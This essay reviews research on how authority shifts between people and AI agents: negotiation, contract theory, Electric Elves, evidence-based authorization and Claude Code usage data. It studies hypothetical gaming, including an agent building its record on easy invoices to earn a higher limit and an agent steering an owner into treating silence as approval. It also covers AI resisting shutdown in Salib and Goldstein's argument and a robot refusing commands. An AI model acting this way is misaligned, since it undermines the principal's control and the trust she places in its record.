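Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, give a different reason for letting agents negotiate. They start from how people work together. Partners make what the paper calls a Basic Compact, an often unspoken agreement to work towards shared goals and prevent breakdowns in coordination. They have to keep renewing it, and anyone who intends to drop out must tell the others. For instance, a driver rushing someone to hospital might turn on the hazard lights to warn other drivers not to expect him to drive predictably.

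When the situation changes, partners may have to negotiate the goal itself. Klein and colleagues therefore ask that agents be able to make their current and possible goals known, so that the right people can join in. They criticise planning software that takes in goals and produces a plan as if the plan were complete. If the owner's cash runs short on day 5, a useful agent would ask whether she now cares more about avoiding late fees or keeping money for wages. An agent that could only ask for a higher spending limit could not raise that question.

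Waiting until the agent reaches its limit can also cause problems. Klein and colleagues describe aircraft automation that quietly compensates for ice on a wing until it nears the limit of its authority. The crew then take over late and unprepared. A payment agent that rearranges due dates for a week without mentioning the shortage would leave the owner in a similar position.

Klein and colleagues make a weaker case for two-way agreement than it first appears. They also want people to be able to direct agents, through policies that limit autonomous behaviour and that people can change while the agent is running. They thought that no automation available or expected at the time could fully enter into the kind of compact that people have with one another, and that future agents might do so only as a young child or a novice does. Language models have since made it much easier for software to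 discuss goals, but an agent that discusses a shared goal fluently may still drop it without notice.

Negotiation also takes time and attention, and Klein and colleagues expect all partners to limit both. They point out, too, that making agents more adaptable can make them less predictable. For example, an owner who renegotiates the payment rules every other day may no longer know which bills her agent will pay.

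### Two proposals from 2026

Tomašev and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, apply the two-way view to a market in which people and AI agents hire one another. Before committing, an agent can discuss the task and its limits and bid for the work. The parties then formalise the result in a smart contract, a program that carries out agreed terms automatically. The contract should protect the party taking on the work as rigorously as the delegator, so it should include both a renegotiation clause and compensation if the delegator cancels the task.

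These protections clearly make sense when an AI agent hires a person, a case Tomašev and colleagues also have in mind. A courier who has turned down other work loses income if the agent cancels. It's harder to see what compensation would mean for a software agent, which has no living expenses. The money would presumably go to the company that runs it.

One part of their proposal would force a renegotiation in long chains of agents hiring other agents. At fixed points, an agent would have to either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for an updated transfer of authority. They also suggest cooldown periods before agents can bid again for a task, so that it doesn't pass back and forth between barely qualified agents. These periods slow down reassignment but don't give anyone a right to withdraw, unlike the cooling-off period a consumer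 may have after a purchase.

Tomašev and colleagues see obstacles to negotiation in both the protocols and the agents. A2A, a protocol that Google introduced for communication between agents, has no built-in way to negotiate scope, cost and liability before an agent takes on a task. They consider free-form text too brittle a substitute. They also warn that a model's tendency to please and follow instructions may make it less likely to challenge a request. An agent might therefore rarely propose better terms, even if the protocol allowed it to.

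CHANGE, a proposed framework for running systems of AI agents, includes a more modest form of negotiation. Biswas, Bhatt and Vaidhyanathan (2026), in *Architecting AgentOps Needs CHANGE*, give the example of Alice, a customer-support agent. A long-standing customer asks for a refund that fits no existing rule. Alice requests temporary permission to handle the case and explains its reasoning, and a supervisor approves, rejects or modifies the request. If Alice resolves similar cases well, its limits can expand to include them. Biswas and colleagues also allow a system to adjust the limits without a person's involvement.

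Although Biswas and colleagues call this step "Negotiate", the supervisor decides, and they describe no right for Alice to decline modified terms. Someone who thinks that the principal alone should decide could accept this part of CHANGE almost unchanged. *Self++* goes no further, since only the user has the right it calls "negotiability". Of the three, only Tomašev and colleagues propose contracts that also bind the principal.

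Neither Tomašev and colleagues nor Biswas and colleagues report a trial. Biswas and colleagues suggest testing their framework in simulations, with the rate of successful negotiations as one measure. That measure could be misleading, because a supervisor who approves everything would produce a perfect rate, and so might an agent that asks only for what it expects to get.

### What contract theory adds

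Economists have long studied how the chance to renegotiate can damage an agreement. One problem is hold-up, in which a party demands better terms because others have come to depend on it.

Suppose the owner has to spend 300 euros' worth of her time connecting a vendor's payment agent to her bank and accounts, and that this work would be useless with any other agent. A year of the service is worth 600 euros to her and costs the vendor 100 to provide, so the deal creates 200 euros of value. They agree on a price of 200, which would leave her 100 ahead. Once she has done the set-up, the vendor demands a new price. She can't recover the 300 euros, so they are now bargaining over the 500-euro difference between what the service is worth to her and what it costs the vendor. If they split it equally, the price rises to 350 and she ends the year 50 euros down. If she had foreseen this, she would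 have turned down the deal, even though both sides could have gained from it.

Oliver Hart and John Moore, in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988), study a buyer and a seller who can't describe every future situation in terms a court could verify. The two can include a procedure for revising the price, but they can also agree to replace the whole contract. Hart and Moore show that this option severely limits which revisions a contract can achieve, and that the parties generally can't secure the best level of investment on both sides. The limits also depend on how the parties can communicate.

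The expectation of renegotiation can weaken an agreement even when nobody makes threats. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole, in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts* (1990), consider a worker whose pay depends on results, which gives him a reason to work hard. Once he has done the work but before the results are in, the risk to his pay no longer motivates him, and both sides would prefer to switch to a fixed sum. But if he expects that switch, he has less reason to work hard.

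The owner's weekly limit of 5,000 euros could fail in a similar way. An agent that expects her to raise the limit for anything urgent can spend the whole budget by Wednesday on bills that could have waited. When an important supplier threatens on Friday to stop deliveries, she raises the limit because refusing would hurt her more. If this keeps happening, the limit no longer restrains the agent.

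An agent that keeps no money and gains nothing from a better price may still hold up its owner, because its vendor has a stake. A vendor that charges for each action earns more when the agent's scope grows. Training could have a similar effect. If developers reward an agent for finished tasks, and agents with more authority finish more of them, training may favour requests that arrive when the owner can hardly refuse. That is a conjecture, but the budget problem could arise even without incentives or foresight, since an agent that pays bills in the order they arrive could use up the budget by Wednesday.

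Renegotiation may in one respect be easier with an AI agent than with a person. In *Contracts as Reference Points* (2008), Hart and Moore argue that people judge an outcome against what they feel the contract entitled them to, and perform grudgingly if they feel short-changed. Loose terms leave more room for such grievances. An agent that holds no grudges would remove part of this problem, although the owner could still feel cheated.

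Tomašev and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce dependence on one agent or make failure costly for it. An agent that defaults might have to pay the extra cost of a replacement, or put down a deposit that it would lose if it failed. Agents could also save their progress in a standard form so that another could continue the work. This last idea has the advantage of not requiring the agent to own anything. Suppose the owner could move most of her set-up to a rival that also charges 200 euros, with only 50 euros' worth of work to redo. Switching would then be worth 350 euros to her. The first vendor couldn't leave her with less than that, so she would finish the year at least 50 euros ahead.

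### Whether an AI system should be able to make contracts

A two-way agreement would mean more if the agent could enforce its side. The law generally treats software as a tool that people and companies use to make contracts. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly all American states have adopted, recognises contracts formed by automated programs even if no person reviewed them. The parties to those contracts are the people or companies using the programs. A contract between the owner and her agent would therefore in practice be between her and the agent's vendor.

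In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that letting some future AI systems own property and enforce contracts would reduce the risk of conflict with people. They are concerned with highly capable systems whose goals conflict with ours. If people can switch off or retrain such a system at will, it has a reason to resist or strike first, and people who foresee this have a reason to act before it does. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would be better off at peace. Property and contract rights would let the two sides trade, so each would have future gains to lose by starting a conflict.

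Ugo Pagallo has suggested a more limited arrangement based on the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a master set aside for a slave to trade with. Creditors could generally claim against the master up to the value of the fund. A similar fund for an AI agent would give the people it deals with something to claim against, without making the agent a legal person.

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argue against legal personhood for AI systems in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017). They warn that people could use artificial persons to avoid liability, and that the law would have no good way to hold those artificial persons to account. If an owner's agent were the only party liable for a mistaken payment, the owner might win her case and find that the agent had no money.

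Giving agents enforceable rights also conflicts with oversight. If an agent had a right to finish its job, revoking its authority could be a breach of contract. Tomašev and colleagues say that users should be able to withdraw consent at any time, but subject to the agreement's terms or exit penalties. A penalty could discourage an owner from stopping an agent she has begun to distrust. Salib and Goldstein's argument concerns AI systems with their own goals, which are the systems people most need to be able to stop. It is still a theoretical question whether enforceable rights would make such a system safer, by giving it something to lose, or less safe.

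The argument from conflict doesn't apply to the owner's payment agent, because the agent has no interests for a contract to protect. Giving it property would also create a stake it could use in bargaining. The owner can let it propose new terms and hand work back without giving it any right to keep the job. If she wants to be able to claim compensation for its mistakes, she can ask the vendor for a deposit, and she can still revoke the agent's authority on day 3 without owing it anything.

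## The view that authority should shift by rule

When the owner can't be reached on day 3, the bill goes unpaid if only the principal can decide, and there is no one to negotiate with. A third view is that the parties should set the conditions for shifting authority before the work begins, and that software should apply them automatically. Authority then shifts when the conditions are met, even if no one is available to agree.

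The case for this view rests on the limits of human supervisors. In the office where Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe tested their agents (*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, 2002), people took about five minutes on average to answer a request on their workstation, an hour on a handheld device, and two days to say whether they would give a research talk. Anyone who depended on the answer had to wait. A prompt answer may also be a poor one. Mirsky and colleagues point out that passing a decision to a person achieves little if she lacks the context, time or expertise to make it. An owner can think more carefully when she writes a rule at her desk on day 1 than when she answers a message between two flights.

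Someone who thinks the principal alone should decide could accept a simple rule, since it is a standing permission. The two views conflict when the rule is a calculation. Software might estimate how soon the principal will reply, how good the agent's judgment is and how much harm a delay would do, and then give the agent the decision whenever that has the higher expected value. The principal has agreed to the method, but she doesn't know in advance which decisions it will give to the agent.

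### An office assistant with a five-minute limit

Electric Elves was a team of software agents at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. Each researcher had an agent called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, volunteered its user for talks and ordered lunch. Its most frequent and most difficult task was judging whether its user would get to a meeting on time. The user could usually judge this better, but Friday couldn't keep interrupting to ask.

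In the first version, Friday learned from examples what each user preferred and when the user wanted to make the decision. When it asked a user to decide, it waited indefinitely for an answer, while colleagues sat in the meeting room with no news. The developers therefore added a five-minute limit, after which Friday would act by itself.

This reduced the waiting but led to other failures. One agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because it had run out of time and had to choose something. Tambe's agent cancelled a meeting with the division director, and on another occasion volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give. Another agent postponed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. It correctly applied a rule it had learned, but the rule didn't account for the nuisance to everyone else.

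A fixed time limit returns the decision to the agent after the same wait, whatever is at stake. This does little harm if the agent's judgment is nearly as good as the user's. But an agent often asks because its judgment is worse, and waiting five minutes for a reply doesn't improve it.

### Transfer-of-control strategies

Earlier rules for handing over a decision had various triggers, such as high uncertainty or the risk of serious harm. Under most of them, the agent chose only once, either to ask and wait or to act. Scerri and colleagues replaced this single choice with a transfer-of-control strategy, a sequence of steps that the agent plans in advance and follows until someone makes the decision.

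Some steps pass the decision to a person or an agent, possibly for a limited time. H(5)A, for example, means that the human has five minutes to decide before the decision passes to the agent. Other steps, written D, change arrangements with other people to allow more time. Friday could tell the other attendees that a meeting will start 15 minutes late. The strategy HDA therefore means that Friday asks the user, postpones the meeting if no answer comes, and decides without the user if there is still no answer.

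To compare strategies, the agent needs four quantities: how good each party's decision is likely to be, how soon each is likely to respond, how much harm waiting does, and what a postponement loses and gains. The value of a decision at a given moment is its expected quality minus the harm from the wait so far. The value of a strategy is the average of this over the times at which an answer might come.

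### How long an agent should wait

Suppose a person's answer is worth 10 and the agent's own decision is worth 6. The person's reply times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 5 minutes, so the chance of a reply in the next minute is the same however long the agent has already waited. Waiting t minutes reduces either value by 0.05t², or 0.05 after one minute and 5 after ten.

If the agent decides at once, it gets 6. If it asks and waits indefinitely, it gets 10 minus the average penalty for waiting. The average of t² for this distribution is 2 × 5² = 50, so the average penalty is 2.5 and the result is 7.5.

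The agent can do better by asking, then taking the decision back if no reply has arrived by some time T. Replies arrive at a rate of 0.2 per minute, and each is worth 4 more than the agent's own decision, so waiting brings an expected gain of 0.8 per minute. The loss from delay is 0.05t² after t minutes, so it grows by 0.1t per minute. The gain exceeds this added loss until minute 8, which makes 8 minutes the best limit. The 3.2 already lost by then doesn't affect the choice because the agent can't recover it.

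Averaging over all reply times gives the value of any limit T as 7.5 + (0.5T − 1.5)e^(−T/5).

| What the agent does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Decides at once | 6.0 |
| Asks, and decides after 3 minutes | 7.5 |
| Asks, and decides after 8 minutes | 8.0 |
| Asks, and decides after 15 minutes | 7.8 |
| Asks, and waits indefinitely | 7.5 |

About 80% of replies arrive within the 8 minutes. Waiting 15 minutes instead loses only about 0.2, so the exact limit matters far less than an accurate estimate of the reply time. If the person has left her desk and takes an hour on average to reply, the best limit drops to 40 seconds. Keeping to 8 minutes would then be worth only 3.6, less than deciding at once, and waiting indefinitely would be worth −350. This is why Electric Elves needed different strategies for users in different places.

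A time limit also helps only if the cost of waiting accelerates. If each minute costs a steady 0.5, waiting indefinitely is worth 7.5, but taking the decision back after 8 minutes lowers that to 7.2. The expected gain of 0.8 per minute always exceeds the cost, so the agent has no reason to stop waiting. Scerri and colleagues prove more generally that if the reply rate is constant and the cost doesn't accelerate, an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting.

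Postponing the deadline can also help. Suppose that at minute 8 the agent can postpone it by 8 minutes, with a penalty of 1. This returns the agent to its starting position, which is worth 8.0, whereas deciding now would be worth 6. Postponing therefore gains 2 for a penalty of 1, and having the option raises the value of the whole strategy from 8.0 to about 8.2. But the same calculation applies at each new deadline, so an agent could end up postponing a meeting 50 times. The developers of Electric Elves increased the penalty for each further delay and ruled out a fourth.

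For the 740-euro invoice, by contrast, waiting costs nothing until the bank's last payment run of the day and the whole late fee after it. The agent should therefore ask as soon as the invoice arrives and, if no one has answered, decide for itself just before the cut-off. If the cut-off is at half past six, a rule that lets the agent act at six is more sensible than one that lets it act after five minutes, which would remove most of the afternoon for a reply without any benefit.

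All these results depend on the person's answer being worth having. Electric Elves was designed on the assumption that any reply from a user would be correct. If a hurried person's answer is worth only 7, the agent should wait 2 minutes for it, and if the answer is worth 6 or less, the agent has no reason to ask.

### Electric Elves after the change

The second version of Friday chose its strategies with a Markov decision process. This is a model of the situations an agent can be in, the actions it can take in each, the chances of what happens next, and the payoffs. Standard methods can then find the best action for every situation. The model for a single meeting had 2,800 situations, which differed in details such as the time, the user's location and earlier delays.

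Ten people in one research group used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and their agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and the agents usually made at least half the delays on their own. The group also chose speakers for its research meetings by auction, with the agents bidding for their users. The agents settled five of seven auctions automatically, and a person settled the other two because of exceptional circumstances, such as a first-time visitor.

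According to Scerri and colleagues, the agents never repeated the serious mistakes of the first version. Most of the remaining errors were small, such as asking a user a few minutes too early. The model's calculations suggest why a strategy did so much better than either simpler choice. For a small meeting with the user in the office, acting alone had a value of 14.8, asking and waiting indefinitely had a value of −277, and asking but eventually taking the decision back had a value of 41.9.

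This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence for the method. The people who built the system were among its users, and they compared it only with an earlier version that they knew had failed. Users also adapted to the agents, and some came to meetings a minute or two early in case their agent decided they were late and postponed the meeting. The stakes were also modest. The worst thing a Friday did was cancel a meeting, which people can reschedule, whereas a bank transfer to a fraudster often can't be recovered.

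More complicated strategies weren't always better. Scerri and colleagues generated random groups of between 3 and 25 decision-makers and found that the best strategy had more than one transfer of control in 70% of cases. When waiting did very little harm, most of the best strategies gave the decision to the best decision-maker. When the harm grew quickly, most gave that decision-maker a short time and then let the agent act. For the auctions, where conditions hardly changed from week to week, a three-line program that had the agent ask first and take over later closed the bidding at nearly the same time as the full model. A company whose invoices are much alike could probably also use a simple rule.

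### Limits on the calculation

In simulations, Friday asked less often as its user's expected reply time grew, and above a certain point it stopped asking. This makes sense if the aim is to keep a meeting on schedule, but it would worry an owner, because her agent would have the most authority when she was least able to check on it.

The developers of Electric Elves found that users wanted some control over these choices, and let them add constraints on the calculation. Some users forbade their agents to move meetings to lunchtime. A user could also forbid Friday to act alone in the last five minutes before a meeting if the others had already heard whether the user was coming. The agent also had to avoid getting into any situation where the constraints forbade every possible action. Similarly, an owner who forbids all payments above 800 euros would not want her agent to promise a supplier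 900 euros by tonight, because it would then have to break either the promise or the rule.

Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues put such constraints at the centre of KAoS, a set of software services for governing agents. A KAoS policy permits, forbids or requires a kind of action, or waives a requirement. The software enforces policies from outside the agent, so they don't depend on how its developers wrote it, and people can change them while the agent is running. *Kaa* (2005), short for "KAoS adjustable autonomy", describes an added component that can make some changes itself. When something calls for an adjustment, Kaa compares the expected value of the available options, including making no change, and carries out the best.

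Besides changing an agent's permissions, Kaa can change what the agent has to do, what it is able to do, or the situation it is in. For the 740-euro invoice, a system like this could raise the limit for one payment, waive the duty to ask the owner first, give the agent access to a second bank account, or ask the supplier for another day. Asking for another day would often be best because it might avoid the fee without giving the agent more authority to spend, but a protocol that could adjust only the spending limit could not offer that option.

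A system that can rewrite permissions is an agent with a great deal of authority, so the owner would also need policies for what Kaa may change. She might let it tighten any rule but loosen only those she has listed. *Kaa* mainly proposes a design and doesn't show whether people supervised by such a system would understand its changes or agree with them.

### Authority that depends on current evidence

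A rule can also respond to evidence that the agent is reliable. The most detailed recent proposal is Shajari's *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026). The principal sets a ceiling on the agent's authority, and the software works out how much authority, up to that ceiling, the current evidence justifies. Authority can shrink or recover as the evidence weakens or improves, but only the principal, or someone else with the right to do so, can raise the ceiling.

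The software first checks that each piece of evidence is still valid and applies to present conditions. It then works out which claims about the agent the remaining evidence supports, and uses a policy to turn those claims into specific permissions and limits. In Shajari's main example, an agent trades shares after passing tests in calm markets. When prices begin to swing violently, the tests no longer apply, even though the agent has not changed. The software could lower the agent's position limits, require a person to approve each trade, or restrict the agent to making recommendations.

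The owner could set a ceiling of 800 euros per invoice but keep the agent's limit at 500 until there is enough evidence to raise it. That evidence might be a record of correct payments and a recent check of the supplier's bank details. If the supplier then sends new bank details, the old check no longer applies, and the limit for that supplier returns to 500. An update to the agent's model could have a similar effect, because the earlier version made the payments on record. Shajari applies the same principle to agents that learn new skills or rewrite their own instructions as they work.

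Delayed actions need another safeguard, because an agent's authority may shrink while a trade it has permission to make waits in a queue. In Shajari's system, every change in authority advances a counter, and the system records the counter's current value in each permission it issues. If the counter has changed by the time the trade is about to take effect, the system rejects the trade and the agent has to ask again.

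As Shajari acknowledges, many of these parts already exist. The closest earlier system, Earned Authority, also has a fixed ceiling set by the user. It allows authority to be reduced freely but requires evidence to expand it. Shajari's main addition is the explicit chain from evidence to claims to authority. The tests so far cover one trading prototype connected to a simulated broker, and show that the software followed its rules in scripted situations. They don't show that the rules would prevent harm in a real market, or even that an agent with a good record is safer to trust with more authority.

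Evidence from an agent's record also accumulates slowly. If an agent has paid 20 invoices without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. It takes 59 correct payments in a row to show that the rate is below 5%, and about 300 to show that it is below 1%. These figures assume that the invoices are alike and that one error doesn't make another more likely. The owner's agent is very unlikely to see 59 large invoices in 14 days, so a rule for this delegation would have to depend more on checks of the supplier and the payment than on the agent's record.

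### Who should change the level when the person is present

Research on aircraft and control rooms has compared *adaptive* automation, in which the system changes how much it does, with *adaptable* automation, in which a person makes that change. Experiments have produced mixed results on which is better.

*Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System for Invoking Automation* (Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, 2006) reports experiments in which people monitored gauges, managed resources and kept a moving target on track. The tracking task could switch between manual and automatic control. In one experiment, a system switched it based on electrical signals from the participant's brain, and in another, participants switched it themselves. Those who switched it themselves managed resources less well, were less aware of the gauge readings and reported a higher workload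 than those with the adaptive system. Deciding when to hand over a task is extra work, and this result suggests that it can take attention from other tasks.

In *Adaptable and Adaptive Automation for Supervisory Control of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, Kidwell, Calhoun and colleagues (2012) tested people supervising several simulated unmanned vehicles. The adaptive system changed the level of automation based on the person's performance. When people set the level themselves, their workload was again higher, but this time they were better at detecting changes and more confident in their decisions.

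In *A Comparison of Adaptive and Adaptable Automation under Different Levels of Environmental Stress*, Sauer, Kao and Wastell (2012) trained 36 people for three hours on a simulated process-control task and tested them for four, partly in loud noise. One group set the level of automation themselves. For the others, it changed either when certain events occurred or when their performance changed. No group clearly performed best. People who set the level themselves managed the system more actively and felt more confident, while those whose level followed their performance reported the most workload, fatigue and anxiety.

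The results may disagree partly because the switching had different triggers. Switching based on mental load could help people before they fall behind, whereas switching based on performance changes their job just as things are going badly. The tasks and measures also differed, so this is only one possible explanation. Still, the results give designers a reason not to assume that automatic switching will make a person's job easier.

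Participants in all of these experiments were at their controls throughout, so the results apply to an owner who is busy but are little evidence about one who is on a plane and can't set the level by hand. When the owner is available, the gains in confidence and active management are a modest argument for letting her set the level herself, provided she doesn't have to do so often.

### Cases that no rule foresaw

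A rule can only use conditions that somebody thought to include. For example, Shajari's software reduces an agent's authority when a change affects evidence that the software has on record as relevant. It can't respond to a change that nobody connected to that evidence, and Shajari leaves open the problem of how to detect unknown changes. If a supplier's email account has been hacked but its bank details are the same, a check of the bank details won't detect the hack.

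Calculations have a related weakness, since they produce an answer even when the model behind them is wrong. Mirsky and colleagues warn that guarantees proved for a model may fail if an agent misreads an instruction, lacks relevant information or uses a tool with unexpected effects. They want transfer-of-control models for today's agents to allow for uncertainty about tools, permissions and whether an action can be undone. In the gym case, the agent's test cancelled another customer's booking, and a model that treated the test as harmless would have given the agent no reason to ask first.

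The usual remedy is a default for everything the rules don't cover. Shajari's system denies any significant action it hasn't expressly permitted. This limits the damage from a missing rule, but an agent facing a new situation has to wait for its principal, who may be unavailable. Automatic rules therefore help most when the principal is absent during routine work. For unfamiliar work, they are little improvement over leaving the decision to her alone.

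### Switching back and forth

Authority that shifts automatically can shift too often. Scerri and colleagues note that an agent that reacts to each moment separately may keep taking and returning control, with worse results than one longer postponement. Planning the whole sequence avoids this within a single decision, but it doesn't help when authority depends on a score that the system updates after every task.

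Suppose the owner's agent has a limit of 800 euros when at least 19 of its last 20 payments were correct, and 500 euros otherwise. An agent that is always 95% reliable will have the higher limit about 74% of the time. On average, its limit will change by chance alone once every 28 payments, and the owner, the bookkeeper and the suppliers will all have to keep up with the changes.

A thermostat avoids constant switching by turning the heating on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one. The owner could similarly grant the higher limit after 20 correct payments in a row, and withdraw it only after three errors in the last 20. An agent that is 95% reliable makes at least three errors in its last 20 payments only about 8% of the time, so it would usually keep the limit once it had earned it. However, an agent that has become less reliable also keeps the limit for longer. Errors that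 could be very expensive need a separate rule that lowers the limit after just one.

### Building a record on easy work

If a good record brings more authority, an agent can gain authority by choosing which tasks count toward its record. Suppose an agent pays 99% of routine invoices correctly but only 80% of unusual ones, such as foreign or disputed bills, and one invoice in ten is unusual. Its overall accuracy is 97.1%. If it hands every unusual invoice back to the owner, its accuracy rises to 99%. A rule that raises the limit at 98% accuracy would then reward the agent for avoiding difficult work, and the new limit would apply to unusual invoices too.

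Even if the agent doesn't intend this pattern, it could result from training that rewards completed tasks, or from an honest habit of handing back whatever the agent finds difficult. That habit is usually worth encouraging. The owner shouldn't simply count each handback as a failure, because that would give the agent a reason to keep bills it can't deal with.

The owner could instead keep separate records for different kinds of invoice and raise the limit only for the kinds the agent has handled well. Shajari's requirement that evidence apply to present conditions would support this, as long as someone had defined the kinds sensibly. She could also choose some of the cases herself, including a few difficult ones, and check the agent's answers before any money leaves the account. That would take some of the time she hoped to save.

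Mirsky and colleagues note that an agent can model how its behaviour will affect what people later delegate to it. They add that gaining autonomy shouldn't replace respecting the limits a user has chosen. An agent that wanted a higher limit for bad reasons could pay every small invoice correctly until it got one, and its record would look just like a trustworthy agent's. The owner should therefore base the ceiling on how much she could afford to lose, however good the record is.

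## Who may open a negotiation

An owner can let her agent ask for a higher spending limit without letting it set one. Asking and deciding are separate rights, and a protocol has to assign at least four rights: to propose an expansion of the agent's authority, to propose a contraction, to decide on a proposal, and to change the rules of negotiation.

| Right | The principal alone decides | Two-way agreement | Authority shifts by rule |
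|---|---|---|---|
| Propose an expansion | The owner, or the agent by asking | Either side | Either side, or an event that the rule names |
| Propose a contraction | Either side; the agent may also refuse work | Either side; the agent may also hand work back | Either side, or an event that the rule names |
| Decide | The owner | Both sides; for Falcone and Castelfranchi, sometimes the agent alone | Software that applies the rule |
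| Change the rules of negotiation | The owner | Both sides | The owner, before work begins |

The views barely differ on who may propose a change, but they do differ on who decides and who may change the rules. A principal can give away the right to change the rules without noticing. Suppose that on day 2 the agent suggests, to save the owner time, counting any request she leaves unanswered for two hours as approved. If she agrees, she hasn't approved any payment, but from then on the agent decides any request she is too busy to answer in time.

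*An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues, 2026) treats the right to open a negotiation as a separate kind of authority. An agent may have authority to carry out a task, divide it into parts, start new tasks, or reconfigure the collaboration. Reconfiguring includes changing who takes part and which constraints apply, and only agents at the top of the paper's five-level scale may do it. One constraint in the paper requires human approval before new software goes live. An agent with authority over constraints could presumably remove it.

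*Adjustable Autonomy Challenges in Personal Assistant Agents* (Maheswaran, Tambe and colleagues, 2003) describes a weaker form of the same power. It defines adjustable autonomy as the strategies an agent uses to choose whether it, a user or another agent makes a decision. Making that choice already gives the agent part of the right to decide.

Yang (2026), in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, describes a design for personal agents in which an agent may request authorisation but can't alter its resource limits, the audit log, the shutdown channel or the policy used to decide its requests. These run under a separate administrative identity. If the policy is missing or a credential has expired, the system refuses the action.

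### What users and agents do in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions, many of them with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, Claude Code asks before running commands or changing files, but users can turn on full auto-approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions.

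Experienced users tend to grant an agent more authority in advance, then interrupt it while it works. Anthropic interprets this as a sign of active monitoring. But users who approve each step can reject a bad one, so they rarely need to interrupt. The increase in interruptions among experienced users may therefore partly reflect a change in how they stop the agent rather than closer monitoring.

The news site The Decoder interpreted the same figures to mean that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". In a 20-turn session, interruptions would rise from one to a little under two. Whether that is enough depends on how many mistakes there were to catch, which the interruption rate doesn't measure.

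Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for 500,000 of these stops and 500,000 user interruptions.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
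| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | To take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Requests for access or approval make up 23% of the agent's stops, but many of these are probably not proposals to expand its scope. A missing password may belong to an account that the user always meant the agent to use, and approving one command doesn't change the agent's limits. Users' most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to give the agent missing context or correct it, which doesn't withdraw any authority. The logs therefore show people and agents constantly adjusting the work, but provide little evidence of how often either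 side tries to change the terms of the delegation.

These logs also come from one company, and the Claude Code data come mostly from software engineering, where users can test the result before relying on it. An owner can't test a bank transfer this way. Anthropic points out that Claude did the classifying, that privacy rules kept its researchers from checking the underlying data by hand, and that experienced users may take on harder tasks. The default settings also push newcomers towards approving each step. People who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start, since those who disliked it would have left. The agent may also have asked unnecessary questions or failed to ask necessary ones.

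### When software can take control

Claude Code limits its own autonomy when it stops to ask. Researchers have also tested robots that can take control from a person.

In *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019) had people operate a robot with only its camera feed and a map to see by. An operator could steer it with a joypad or click on a destination and let it drive there. In the operator-only condition, only the person could switch between these two modes. In the mixed-initiative condition, a software controller could also switch if the robot made much less progress towards its destination than an expert planner would predict.

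The first experiment used a simulated robot and 16 people. They finished the course in 374 seconds on average with mixed initiative, compared with 419 when only they could switch, and reported a lower workload. But they had all done the operator-only trial seven months earlier, so practice may explain some of the improvement. When only the software could switch, they averaged 392 seconds and reported the lowest workload. The software switched about 3 times per trial, compared with about 10 for operators in sole charge, so many of the operators' switches were probably unnecessary.

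The advantage disappeared in a second experiment, in which 12 people searched part of a university building with a real robot. They did the conditions in different orders, which reduced the effect of practice. The average time was 328 seconds with operator-only switching and 350 with mixed initiative, a difference that was not statistically significant. Switches rose from about 9 to 15 per trial, but the software made only 3.4 of them, so the operators switched more often than when they had sole control, as we would expect if they kept taking control back.

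Chiou and colleagues attribute the result to conflict over control. For example, when some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, the controller classified this as a failure to make progress and took over. An agent that pays bills could make a similar mistake. If the owner leaves a bill unpaid because she is disputing it, an agent that relies on due dates might treat the bill as forgotten and pay it.

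In Schermerhorn and Scheutz's *Dynamic Robot Autonomy*, people were happier with a robot that took the initiative. Ten students each worked with a simulated robot on an imaginary planet. The student measured rocks by solving multiplication problems. The robot had four minutes to find a spot with a good signal and transmit the results, or the team lost everything.

In one condition, the robot moved and transmitted only on command. In the other, its goals of finding a spot and transmitting became more urgent as time ran out, until they outranked its goal of obeying commands. It would start searching by itself after 150 seconds, announce this, and explain any refusal to stop. Students completed an average of 2.6 of three transmissions with this robot and 0.8 with the obedient one. They also gave this robot about a third fewer commands.

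Nine of the ten students gave the independent robot a command that it refused. Even so, they rated it no more disobedient than the other robot, and more helpful and more like a member of the team. They also tended to find it more cooperative and less annoying, but with ten people those differences were only marginally significant.

The students had good reason to be pleased, because the robot's initiative served a goal they shared and usually saved the mission. Schermerhorn and Scheutz deferred a trial of "incompetent autonomy", in which the robot's independent decisions harm the team. Nobody asked the students to grant the robot authority beforehand, which is also different from approving of its initiative afterwards.

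Schermerhorn and Scheutz compared a robot that took the initiative with one that waited for orders, but neither experiment included a robot that could propose a change and wait for an answer. A robot that asked "Shall I look for a place to transmit?" might have saved as many missions without refusing any commands. These results support letting agents raise a problem early, but they don't show that an agent needs the right to act on its own proposal.

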